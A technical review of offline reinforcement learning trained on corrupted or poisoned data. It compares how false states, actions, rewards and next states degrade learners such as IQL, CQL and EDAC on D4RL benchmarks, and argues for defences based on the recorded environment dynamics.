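# Offline reinforcement learning from corrupted trajectories, and how far the environment's dynamics can be trusted

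## Offline reinforcement learning and the ways its data can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Most such programs learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has to learn only from a fixed dataset of an earlier controller's actions and their results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. It would be unsafe to let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals have long records of the treatments doctors chose and what happened next.

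In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns about its environment only from the dataset. If a sensor drifts, an annotator makes a mistake or someone edits the file, the error enters training and no later step removes it. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some rely on the recorded dynamics of the environment, arguing that tampering often leaves this part of the data intact. Others assume that any part of the data may be corrupted, and researchers doing more theoretical work look for guarantees that hold whatever an attacker changed.

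### States, actions, rewards and dynamics

Suppose a controller runs a home heating system. Every ten minutes it reads the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day, which together are the state, s. It then sets the boiler's power, which is the action, a. It receives a reward, r, a number that rises with comfort and falls with the fuel burnt, and ten minutes later the sensors give the next state, s'. One such step, (s, a, r, s'), is a transition. A night's transitions in order form a trajectory, in which each next state is also the state of the following step. How quickly the house warms and leaks heat determines the probability of each next state given the current state and action, P(s'|s,a), which is called the environment's dynamics.

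A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and the policy whose actions fill the dataset is the behaviour policy. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s) stands for the return to expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) for the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The two satisfy

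Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s')],

with the average E running over the next states that the dynamics produce. Learning algorithms turn the equation into a training rule. For each recorded transition they move the estimate of Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'), the Bellman target.

Suppose γ is 0.9, an hour of heating in the evening gives a reward of −1, and the warm room that follows has an estimated value of 10. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the log lists a freezing room instead, with a value of 2, the target drops to 0.8 and heating looks like a poor choice. The error also spreads, because the targets for every state that leads to this one use its estimate.

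### What an offline learner cannot check

Levine and colleagues explain that an online learner that overvalues an action will try it, get a worse result than expected, and lower its estimate. Offline, the overestimate stays and feeds into later training targets. They reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which an ordinary online algorithm was trained on fixed data. Its performance first improved and then dropped sharply as training continued, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop. The drop came from actions missing from the data, for which the value estimates were guesses. False records in the data can persist for the same reason. When a log wrongly credits an action with a good outcome, the direct way to find the error is to take the action and observe the result, which an offline learner cannot do.

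The learner also needs coverage, meaning that the dataset represents the states and actions a good policy would visit. If the heating log comes from a controller that never ran the boiler above half power, the learner cannot tell from it what full power would do. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, express this requirement with a constant M. The policy to be imitated may visit no state-action pair more than M times as often as the pair appears in the data. They impose this on the clean data and, separately, on the corrupted data. Correct labels do not make up for missing coverage. Levine and colleagues cite a result on policies trained to copy the best action in each recorded state. The upper bound on such a policy's mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, but only in proportion to the number of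 steps if the learner can gather new states by acting and obtain correct labels for them.

Because coverage is never complete, most offline methods add some form of pessimism, lowering the value estimates of actions that the data support poorly. This guards against gaps in the data, but ordinary pessimism treats a corrupted record as support because the record is in the dataset. Yang and colleagues make this distinction by also penalizing uncertain records within the data.

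### Five ways of learning from a fixed dataset

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. It does not use rewards or next states, so false ones cannot affect it, but it will copy a false action. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends behaviour cloning as a baseline for any offline problem.

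*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning (CQL), which makes value estimates pessimistic by adding a term to the training loss. The term lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of actions in the dataset. With enough weight on this term, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value. The proof accounts for sampling error in the recorded transitions, but not for falsified transitions.

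Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating actions that are not in the dataset. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit V(s) to an upper expectile of the Q-values of recorded actions. This is a kind of average that gives higher values more weight, and it approaches the Q-value of the best recorded action as its parameter τ goes from 0.5 to 1. They train Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'). The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)) so that better-than-expected actions count for more.

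Ensemble methods train several Q-functions and use a low estimate from the set, because the functions should disagree most where data are sparse. EDAC (An et al., 2021) is the one that appears repeatedly in tests with corrupted data.

Decision Transformer, also from 2021, does not use a Bellman target. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a network, similar to a language model, that reads part of a trajectory and predicts the next action from the states, the earlier actions and the "return-to-go", the sum of rewards from each step to the end. The method avoids errors in V(s') because it doesn't use that estimate, but one false reward changes the return-to-go of every earlier step in the trajectory.

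### Which field, by whom, and how much

Corruption can strike any of the four fields of a transition, and it can be accidental or deliberate. The accidental sort reaches even the standard benchmark datasets. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) mentions that a later release of the D4RL collection corrected wrong termination steps, the marks for where a run ended, while the training transitions stayed the same. Experimenters imitate accidents with random noise and malice with an optimized attack. The scheme that Yang and colleagues devised has become a common reference for both, and it looks like this:

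| Field | Random version | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| State s | Add noise of up to ε standard deviations to each dimension | Search the same range for the state in which the recorded action has the lowest estimated value |
| Action a | Add noise of up to ε standard deviations to each dimension | Search the same range for the action with the lowest estimated value |
| Reward r | Replace with a random number between −30ε and 30ε | Multiply by −ε |
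| Next state s' | Add noise of up to ε standard deviations to each dimension | Search the same range for the next state with the lowest estimated value |

The severity of the corruption depends on its rate c, the share of transitions altered (0.3 in the main experiments), and its scale ε, the size of each alteration (set to 1). The experimenters use the factor of 30 for rewards because offline learners tolerate small random changes to rewards, so a milder test would have shown little. For the adversarial searches, they first train an EDAC agent on the clean data and then run 100 steps of gradient descent against its value estimates. This attacker is well informed, but it only makes good situations look bad, one record at a time, without optimizing the harm to the final policy or trying to avoid detection.

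Some tests corrupt all the fields together. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) does this in four passes, each of which alters one field in a fresh random share of the transitions. The headline rate understates the total corruption, because at 30% per pass, about 76% of transitions (1 − 0.7⁴) end up with at least one false field.

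Theorists usually set no limit on the scale of corruption. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) adopts a model from earlier work in which the attacker inspects the whole dataset and rewrites up to a share ε of it in any way, with ε below one half. (Here ε is the corruption rate, not the scale as in the experiments above.) *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that offline learning is generally impossible if the learner does not know this share, in contrast to known results for online learning.

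Records can also go missing, a kind of damage that falls outside the four fields. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) includes cut-off trajectories in its tests on robot data, along with noisy actions and wrong labels.

### Tampering during collection and afterwards

The timing of the interference matters as much as its location. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) distinguish trajectory-level poisoning, which happens while the data are being gathered, from transition-level poisoning, which happens after collection. Their paper, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presents a defence with provable bounds.

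If someone warms the heating system's thermometer with a hand at seven in the evening, the controller reads a false temperature and turns the boiler down. The room then cools, and every later reading that night differs from what it would have been. A single act of tampering during collection has therefore changed the rest of the trajectory. If the person instead edits the seven o'clock entry the next morning, only that entry is false.

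Liu and colleagues therefore measure the two kinds of corruption in different units. A trajectory-level attacker with a budget of r may add, delete or alter r whole trajectories, and a transition-level attacker may do the same to r single transitions. Xu and colleagues report that a commonly used HalfCheetah dataset holds 202,000 transitions in 202 trajectories, so a trajectory averages 1,000 transitions. In the matching dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average is about 197. A tolerance of "1% of the data" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to trajectories or transitions.

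An attacker present during data collection also has more targets. The conference slides of Liu and colleagues list the state, the reward, the action and the behaviour policy itself, whereas a later attacker can only alter stored records. Interfering with the behaviour policy can fill the log with bad decisions while leaving its record of the environment accurate. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the collection rule in two simulated tasks so that random actions replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the intended ones. Assuming the simulator carried out those actions, as a change to the collection rule implies, each next state in the log did follow from the action beside it. If someone had overwritten the actions afterwards, the log would pair actions with consequences they never had.

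### True dynamics and recorded next states

Many papers call the alteration of s' in the file "dynamics corruption" or a "dynamics attack", but "next-state corruption" is a safer name because the environment's actual dynamics stay the same. Editing the heating log changes the data from which a learner estimates P(s'|s,a), or computes V(s') without estimating the dynamics. It does not change how the house loses heat, and the finished policy will have to run in that house. Yang and colleagues write a corrupted next state as a draw from a false rule P̃ in place of P, which is convenient for proofs, but P̃ describes only the file.

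Changing s or a, like changing s', can give a false picture of the dynamics, because the dynamics relate all three fields. If an editor changes "boiler on full" to "boiler off" and leaves the temperatures alone, the log then shows a cold house warming up with the boiler off, although every recorded next state is genuine. Among after-the-fact edits to a single field, only a change to the reward is certain to leave s, a and s' consistent with one another.

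The storage format determines which of these edits are possible. Much of the literature stores each transition as a separate record (s, a, r, s'). The reading at ten past seven then appears twice, as the next state in one record and as the state in the following one, and an experimenter can corrupt either copy and leave the other intact. Comparing the two copies would reveal the mismatch if the records had been kept in order, but algorithms that draw shuffled batches of transitions do not make this comparison.

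Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, the format that Decision Transformer requires, so each state appears only once. This leaves states, actions and rewards as the three independent fields. State corruption now includes next-state corruption, because a false state is both the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next. Both steps therefore contain the same false value. The same nominal corruption rate also affects more transitions. If 30% of stored states are false, about 51% of transitions (1 − 0.7²) have a false state at one end or both, compared with 30% when an experimenter alters only s' in separate records. Scores for "state corruption" are therefore not comparable between the two formats.

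### The standard test

Corrupted training data is a different problem from disturbances that arise after training, such as a thermometer that fails after installation or new windows that change how the house holds heat. Yang and colleagues point out that much earlier work on "robust" offline reinforcement learning addresses the second problem, training on clean data and defending the policy during evaluation. A method can handle one problem well and the other badly. Xu and colleagues combine the two in one set of experiments, training on corrupted data and then perturbing what the policy observes, but most of the evidence on corrupted data comes from tests with no disturbances after training.

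Nearly all of those tests use *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that pairs fixed datasets with simulators for scoring policies. Scoring a new policy on real-world data would mean either running it in the real system or estimating its return from the old data, and Fu, Kumar and colleagues judged that such estimates were not yet reliable enough. The usual tasks are HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The usual dataset is "medium-replay", which contains everything an online algorithm recorded while it trained from scratch to a middling level, including its failures.

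The procedure is short. The experimenter alters a chosen share of the dataset, trains each learner on the altered version, and runs the resulting policy in the untouched simulator, where the true dynamics and true rewards apply. Yang and colleagues average over four random seeds. Results come as a normalized score:

100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

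For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 5,000 gives a score of about 42.5. A score below zero means the policy did worse than the random policy.

The clean simulator makes the test fair in that every learner faces the same true environment, whatever happened to its data. But the test is also easier than practice would be. Fu and colleagues warned that tuning a method's settings in the simulator gives an over-optimistic idea of how it would perform without one. The corruption studies also tailor their methods to the type of corruption, which the owner of a suspect dataset would seldom know. Yang and colleagues list different settings for their method depending on which field was attacked, and Xu and colleagues turn on action repair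 only when actions are corrupt and reward repair only when rewards are.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not explore in depth environments with much randomness, such as financial markets or health care. When the state and action almost completely determine the next state, a false next state is easy to detect. In a noisier environment, the same alteration could be mistaken for chance, so these benchmarks probably overstate how well methods that rely on the dynamics would work there.

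## How corruption in each part of the data damages the learned policy

Corrupted data can harm a policy only through the training steps that use it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses the reward and the next state only in the Bellman target. The state and the action are also used in the weighted copying of recorded actions, so errors in them change what the policy copies.

### From a false field to a bad decision

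Suppose one record in the heating log describes a room at 15 °C. The controller runs the boiler at full power, and ten minutes later the room is at 17 °C. If the action is wrongly recorded as "off", the policy learns to leave the boiler off in a cold room. The value estimates also become less accurate, because Q attributes the two degrees of warming to an idle boiler. If the initial state is wrongly recorded as 22 °C, the policy learns to heat a room that is already warm, and the log has one fewer record of a cold room.

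A false reward or next state leaves the state-action pair intact, so the policy still trains on what the controller really did at 15 °C, but with a distorted estimate of how good that action was. A false reward shifts the target for Q by the size of the error. A false next state puts the value of the wrong state into the target, as when the log listed a freezing room after an hour of heating.

These errors can differ greatly in size because V(s') sums many future rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V(s') can range from 0 to 100. Reversing the sign of one reward moves the target by at most 2, while replacing a good next state with one that leads to no reward can move it by as much as 99.

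A value error also spreads backwards through the data. In a deterministic chain, where each state has one recorded action and one successor, every step back multiplies the error by γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 becomes 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2 twenty steps earlier and about 3.7 a hundred steps earlier. In most datasets, errors shrink faster because similar transitions are averaged. If one of ten similar transitions has a false next state, Q(s,a) settles near the average of the ten targets, with about a tenth of the error. Averaging helps much less when false records are common or their errors all have the same sign.

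IQL weights each action by exp(β(Q − V)), so an error that shifts Q and V equally cancels out and does not change the decision. Errors do damage in states where one action leads to the falsified part of the data and another does not, and the exponential magnifies that damage. With β = 3, the setting that Yang and colleagues use, understating a good action's advantage (Q − V) by 1 cuts its weight to about a twentieth.

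### Which field does most harm

Yang and colleagues compared the four fields in 2023, and later papers use their results as a baseline. The table gives IQL's normalized scores with 30% of the transitions altered. The first three rows cover random corruption of medium-replay data, and the means are simple averages over the three tasks.

| IQL's score when the false field is the | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
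|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.4 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 36.7 |
| Walker2d | 27.2 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 17.7 |
| Hopper | 52.0 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean, random corruption | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| Mean, adversarial corruption | 34.4 | 31.0 | 57.8 | 9.3 |
| Mean, random corruption of medium-expert data | 55.1 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 83.5 |

On Hopper, IQL does barely better than a random policy when next states are corrupted, but still scores around 70 or higher when actions or rewards are. Corrupting next states also does the most harm on Walker2d, though the difference from corrupting states is not much larger than the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, corrupting states clearly does the most harm.

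Which kind of corruption does the most harm also depends on the dataset. In the medium-expert datasets, where half of the records come from an expert, false states do the most harm on all three tasks. This is probably because copying already works well with such data, so wrong weights do little harm, while false states damage the copying itself.

Adversarial corruption changes the order again. When Yang and colleagues replaced random noise in the actions with a search for low-value actions, IQL's mean score fell from 63.3 to 31.0. The policy learns a weighted average of the actions recorded in similar states, so random noise largely averages out, but an attacker's changes all push the average towards worse actions. Corrupting states with the same kind of search did no more harm than random noise on average, and on HalfCheetah it left a higher score (32.6 against 21.4). The search lowers the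 estimated value of a recorded state-action pair, which does not always lower the final policy's score.

None of these rankings compares equal amounts of corruption, because a wrong state and a wrong reward have no common unit. Corrupted rewards rank as fairly harmless even though their errors were very large. The random rewards ranged from −30 to 30, while an expert on HalfCheetah earns about 12 per step.

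### The learner matters as much as the field

The next table gives the same means for other learners, again for random corruption of medium-replay data. The last column is the average loss relative to the score on clean data.

| Learner | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Overall score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% |
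| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 42.3% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 | same as state | 46.0 | not given |

Which field is most harmful to corrupt depends on the learner. EDAC, the ensemble method, has the highest score of any learner when actions are noisy, but loses almost all of its score when states or next states are false. Decision Transformer is instead vulnerable to false actions, because it predicts recorded actions and also reads earlier ones as context, so a false action enters its training twice.

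EDAC and IQL differ mainly in how they turn values into a policy. EDAC picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if that action isn't in the dataset, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. IQL can only copy actions from the dataset, giving some more weight than others. Yang and colleagues tested this difference by keeping IQL's value estimates but replacing the weighted copying with a policy that maximizes Q directly. With 10% corruption in each of the four fields on Hopper and Walker2d, the score dropped almost to zero, well below that of behaviour cloning.

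Behaviour cloning loses only 0.4% on average. Its scores for false rewards and false next states are identical because it uses neither field, and random noise in the actions mostly averages out. Yet its overall score of 23.7 is about the same as that of EDAC, which has lost two thirds of its performance. Because behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards to distinguish successes from failures, it copies both from the medium-replay data.

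Behaviour cloning can outperform IQL when the data is better. On the medium-expert dataset for Walker2d with false states, it scores 106.2 and IQL scores 71.1. But behaviour cloning is not robust to adversarial changes to the actions, which cut its mean score with medium-replay data from 23.8 to 11.6.

### Why false next states are so damaging

Yang and colleagues attribute much of IQL's poor performance with corrupted next states to heavy-tailed targets, in which extreme values occur far more often than in a normal distribution. They trained IQL for three million steps and examined 2,048 of its Bellman targets. Corrupting the next states had given the targets heavy tails, while corrupting the rewards had changed their distribution little. They measured the tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Scores were generally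 lower on datasets with higher kurtosis.

Extreme targets are harmful because IQL trains Q with squared errors. A single target that is off by 100 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 targets that are each off by 1, so a few extreme targets can dominate the fit.

IQL's design suggests that the wild values come from evaluating V at states where it was not trained. IQL trains V only on the recorded states s. In a clean dataset, nearly every next state s' is also the state of another record, so V has been trained there. When an experimenter adds noise to s' alone, the result matches no recorded state and may be a combination of joint angles and speeds that the robot never reaches. IQL avoids evaluating actions that are missing from the data, but it still has to extrapolate V to these false next states.

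Pessimism can make this worse. IQL usually trains two Q-functions and takes the lower estimate. When the targets are erratic, the two estimates differ widely, and the lower one reduces V, which lowers the targets further. Yang and colleagues saw the estimates diverge towards large negative values. With a single Q-function, IQL did better under next-state corruption but worse under most other kinds.

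The heavy tails might be partly a symptom of the damage, since Yang and colleagues measured them after V had already learned from the false data. But they also found that IQL performed much better with false next states when they replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors. This suggests that the heavy tails do cause damage. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) cites the same explanation and extends the problem to policies that continue to learn online after training on corrupted data.

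Yang and colleagues' theory agrees with their experiments only in part. They bound how much of IQL's performance corruption can take away. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the bound is

2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, M the coverage constant, N the number of transitions and ζ the total corruption. Errors in rewards and next states add to ζ in proportion to how far they move the Bellman target. Errors in states and actions add only the logarithm of how far they change the recorded action probabilities. This fits the damage from false next states on Hopper, but gives no hint that false states would be worst on HalfCheetah.

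The bound is also too loose to predict scores. With γ = 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100 R_max, and the bound falls below that only when Mζ/N is under 1/40,000. As the dataset grows, the bound shrinks to zero only if total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. When a fixed 30% of records are false, total corruption grows just as fast.

Once a method can handle extreme targets, corrupted states become the main difficulty. RIQL, Yang and colleagues' robust version of IQL, raises the Hopper score under next-state corruption from 1.3 to 51.5, but its weakest results come when the states themselves are corrupted. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, likewise report that even robust algorithms fail when states, or several fields together, are corrupted.

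No 2026 study appears to have repeated the comparison across all four fields. *Drift Q-Learning* tests only random actions, and mainly to rank methods. Its own method did best at every corruption level on a cube task. On a maze task, another method, ReBRAC, led at the milder levels but fell behind when 40% of the actions were random.

### Why false rewards often do little harm

Averaging explains part of the tolerance for false rewards. If an attacker reverses the sign of the rewards in a random 30% of the records, a true reward of r averages 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r over many similar records. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the better action still looks better. If the attacker instead multiplies the chosen rewards by −2, the average is 0.7r − 0.6r = 0.1r, and differences between actions shrink to a tenth of their true size. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, IQL scored 73.5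 with the reversed rewards and 22.9 with the rewards multiplied by −2.

An offline algorithm can score well even when every reward is false, which averaging cannot explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards in a dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On Hopper's medium dataset, ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, scored 84.8 with the true rewards and 91.5 with the reversed ones. The recorded behaviour scored 44.3, so ATAC had not simply copied it.

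Li and colleagues attribute this result to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. Pessimism makes a learner favour actions that keep it among recorded states for a long time, a tendency they call a survival instinct. A Hopper run stops when the robot falls, so the long runs in the data are those in which it stayed upright. Staying within the data therefore means not falling, and a hopper that doesn't fall usually earns a high true reward.

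They also prove a formal version, in which a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem. It maximizes the recorded reward, right or wrong, without visiting state-action pairs that are missing from the data. If every policy that meets this constraint is nearly optimal, false rewards can do little damage. The learner can therefore succeed if either the rewards are correct or the data are biased in this way.

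The protection weakens when the data lack this bias. HalfCheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot moves, so survival does not distinguish good runs from bad ones. Learners given wrong rewards on this task mostly did no better than behaviour cloning. Hopper's medium-replay dataset comes from many different policies, so a learner can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. ATAC scored 101.5 on this dataset with true rewards and 48.1 with reversed ones.

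Some of the other drops in the study have a different cause. When Li and colleagues falsified the rewards for Hopper and Walker2d, they also deleted the records in which the robot falls. On Hopper's medium-replay data, IQL's score fell from 61.0 to 3.5 with reversed rewards. But it scored only 6.1 with the true rewards and the same records deleted, so the deletion alone can account for most of the drop. ATAC still scored 99.4 with the true rewards after the deletion, so its fall to 48.1 reflects the false rewards.

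Deleting the falls also makes the experiment easier for the learner than a real attack. If the falls stay in the data and the rewards become negative, falling looks attractive because it ends the losses. Li and colleagues also chose each algorithm's settings by testing them in the simulator with the true reward, which the owner of a corrupted dataset could not do. They also left the remaining states, actions and next states intact, and a learner can stay within the data only if the data correctly record where each action leads.

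### What deliberate reward changes achieve

Deliberately corrupted rewards can do more damage than randomly reversed ones. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the whole dataset but does not know which algorithm will learn from it. The attacker changes the rewards so that poor behaviour in the data appears better than good behaviour. The survival instinct offers little protection, because the learner can follow the bad policy without leaving the behaviour covered by the data.

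The attack could change the rewards by only as much in total as reversing 30% of them at random would. The table compares the attack with this random reversal and with reversing every reward. TD3+BC is the online algorithm TD3 with an added incentive to imitate the data.

| Dataset and learner | Clean | 30% reversed at random | Targeted attack | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
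| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |

The targeted attack reduced the combined score by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversal. Most of the difference comes from IQL on Walker2d. On Hopper's medium-replay data, random reversal did slightly more harm, and three of the other four results changed by no more than 15 points. An attack adapted from online learning, which promotes a randomly chosen policy, lowered IQL's score on HalfCheetah to 1.7, so these figures are not a worst case.

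The last column also shows limits to Li and colleagues' result. CQL on Walker2d keeps most of its score when every reward is reversed, which is broadly consistent with a survival instinct, but the other five combinations end below 20. Falls left in the data might explain the low scores on Hopper and Walker2d, but not on HalfCheetah, whose runs never end early. Tolerance of false rewards seems to depend heavily on the algorithm and the dataset, so assuming it for an untested combination would be unwise.

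### Targeted changes to actions and rare sequences

Deliberate changes to actions can be just as harmful. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that estimates which actions contribute most to a trajectory's success and replaces them with bad ones. The attack does not need the dataset's rewards, so it can also target driving logs and similar records, which often have none. On Hopper's medium-expert data, it cut CQL's score from 106.8 to 23.4 and IQL's from 97.4 to 24.2.

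The choice of which actions to replace mattered less on Hopper than on Walker2d. When He and colleagues replaced randomly chosen actions on Hopper, CQL still fell to 31.5, so most of the damage came from the replacements themselves. On Walker2d, IQL scored 25.7 when selected actions were replaced and 62.4 when random ones were. In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, CQL still scored 83.5 on Hopper's medium-expert data with noise in 30% of the actions. The two results are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues do not state what share of the actions they replaced. But the difference makes sense, since noise around the true action tends to average out, unlike a consistently bad replacement.

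An attacker can also target coverage. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy needs examples of whole sequences of decisions as well as single steps. Their coverage ratio C for single steps works like the constant M in Yang and colleagues' theory, and the ratio for a sequence of l steps can reach C^l. If C is 2, a five-step sequence can be 32 times rarer in the data than in the policy's own behaviour. Their upper bound on the value error grows by the same factor, although the actual error may not.

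Zhou and colleagues' attack makes rare sequences of states and actions resemble common ones. A log of motorway driving may hold hours of straight road and only a few turns, and losing those turns would leave a policy unable to steer. They altered 1% of the data, changing each state or action by at most 5% of its largest component. Across four tasks and four learners, the average reward fell by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker first used a trained network to extract features from the data. Behaviour cloning's return on Hopper also fell, from 3,450 to 384.

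That last result is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' tests, where much larger noise in 30% of the records barely reduced behaviour cloning's performance. Behaviour cloning fits a function to pairs of states and actions, and small changes to 1% of the pairs should barely move the fit. Losing rare sequences could still matter if they show how to recover from trouble, but in Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, deleting the sequences did less damage than altering them. They also define the loss by the poisoned policy's reward in a "trigger environment", a term from research on hidden backdoors, so their test conditions may not match those of the other studies. Their experiments give reason to protect rare sequences, but the size of the effect needs independent confirmation.

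## The case for trusting the environment's dynamics

The argument for building a defence on the recorded dynamics is that much tampering never touches the next states. When annotators assign wrong rewards or hostile operators choose bad actions, the log still has the correct next state for each action. The argument doesn't cover false next states, which can be the most damaging kind of corruption for IQL.

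### Why the dynamics should survive

Each record in a log comes about in three steps. The system is in state s with some frequency ρ(s), the behaviour policy picks action a with probability β(a|s), and the environment produces s' with probability P(s'|s,a). Among all the records of s and a, the share that end in s' should therefore be

ρ(s) β(a|s) P(s'|s,a) / [ρ(s) β(a|s)] = P(s'|s,a).

The behaviour policy cancels out of the estimate of P. An expert and a saboteur will leave different numbers of records for each action, but with enough records the proportions of each action's outcomes will be the same. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so an annotator who scores every step wrongly has no effect on the estimate.

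All trajectories from one environment also share the same transition function P, whatever each run was for. A warehouse that gives its robots a new task needs new rewards, but it can reuse its old transition data. Many uncorrupted runs can therefore show that one suspect run is implausible.

The owner of a log can compare the two stored copies of each state, and can also check whether the start and end of a step are physically compatible. A robot moving at one metre per second can't be five metres away a tenth of a second later. The owner can partly check actions too, since the movement should fit the command. Rewards often have no such check, because an annotator can write 0 where 1 was right without contradicting any other field. But if a formula produces the reward from the states, anyone who has the formula can check the reward by recomputing it.

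### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot has come to the same junction 200 times. It went left 100 times, reaching its dock 80 times and a ditch 20 times. It went right 100 times, reaching the dock 30 times and the ditch 70 times. The reward is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for the ditch, so the estimated values are 0.80 for Left and 0.30 for Right. The table shows how four kinds of tampering would affect these estimates.

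| Tampering | Left seems worth | Right seems worth | What stays accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the reward to 0 in 60 Left records that reached the dock | 0.20 | 0.30 | Arrival counts for each action |
| Someone relabels 30 Left-dock records as Right and 30 Right-ditch records as Left | 0.50 | 0.60 | Pairs of states, without their actions |
| Someone changes the arrival in 60 Left records from dock to ditch | 0.20 (from arrival counts) | 0.30 | Actions, rewards and the start of the following record |
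| A hostile operator goes left only 10 times in 200 | about 0.80 | about 0.30 | Every record |

The false rewards make Right look better, but Left still reaches the dock 80% of the time in the log. If the owner knows that the dock's true reward is 1, they can calculate the correct values directly. If not, they can still rank the actions correctly by averaging the rewards recorded at the dock. Of the 110 logged arrivals there, 50 have a reward of 1 and 60 have a reward of 0. A majority vote would wrongly set the dock's reward to 0, but the average is 50/110, or about 0.45. That makes Left worth 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and Right worth 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.14. This works only if the reward depends on where the robot arrives, not on how it got there.

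Relabelling the actions does more damage because it falsifies the estimate of P for both actions while leaving every next state genuine. The attacker chose which records to relabel by their outcome. If 30 labels in each direction had been swapped at random, the estimates would have moved to about 0.65 and 0.45, and Left would still have had the higher one. An inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from the states before and after it, might recover the original labels, but only if the states contain enough detail. A recorded heading would show which way the robot turned, but the state names "junction" and "dock" would not, since 30 of the 110 arrivals at the dock really followed a right turn.

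Changing the arrivals corrupts the estimate of P directly, but it leaves two traces. The following record still starts at the dock, and the edited record shows a reward of 1 for landing in a ditch. An attacker who edits several fields could remove both. A world model, a learned approximation of the dynamics, would learn the false arrivals. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats such models as a target in their own right.

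The hostile operator, by contrast, leaves a truthful log with little information about Left. The standard error of a probability p estimated from n records is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Left, it rises from 0.04 with 100 records to about 0.13 with 10. Ten records are still enough here. Left would look no better than Right only if three or fewer of the ten left turns ended at the dock, and the chance of that is under one in a thousand. But if the operator never went left, trusting the dynamics wouldn't help, because the log would have no records from which to estimate them for Left.

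### What an error in the dynamics costs

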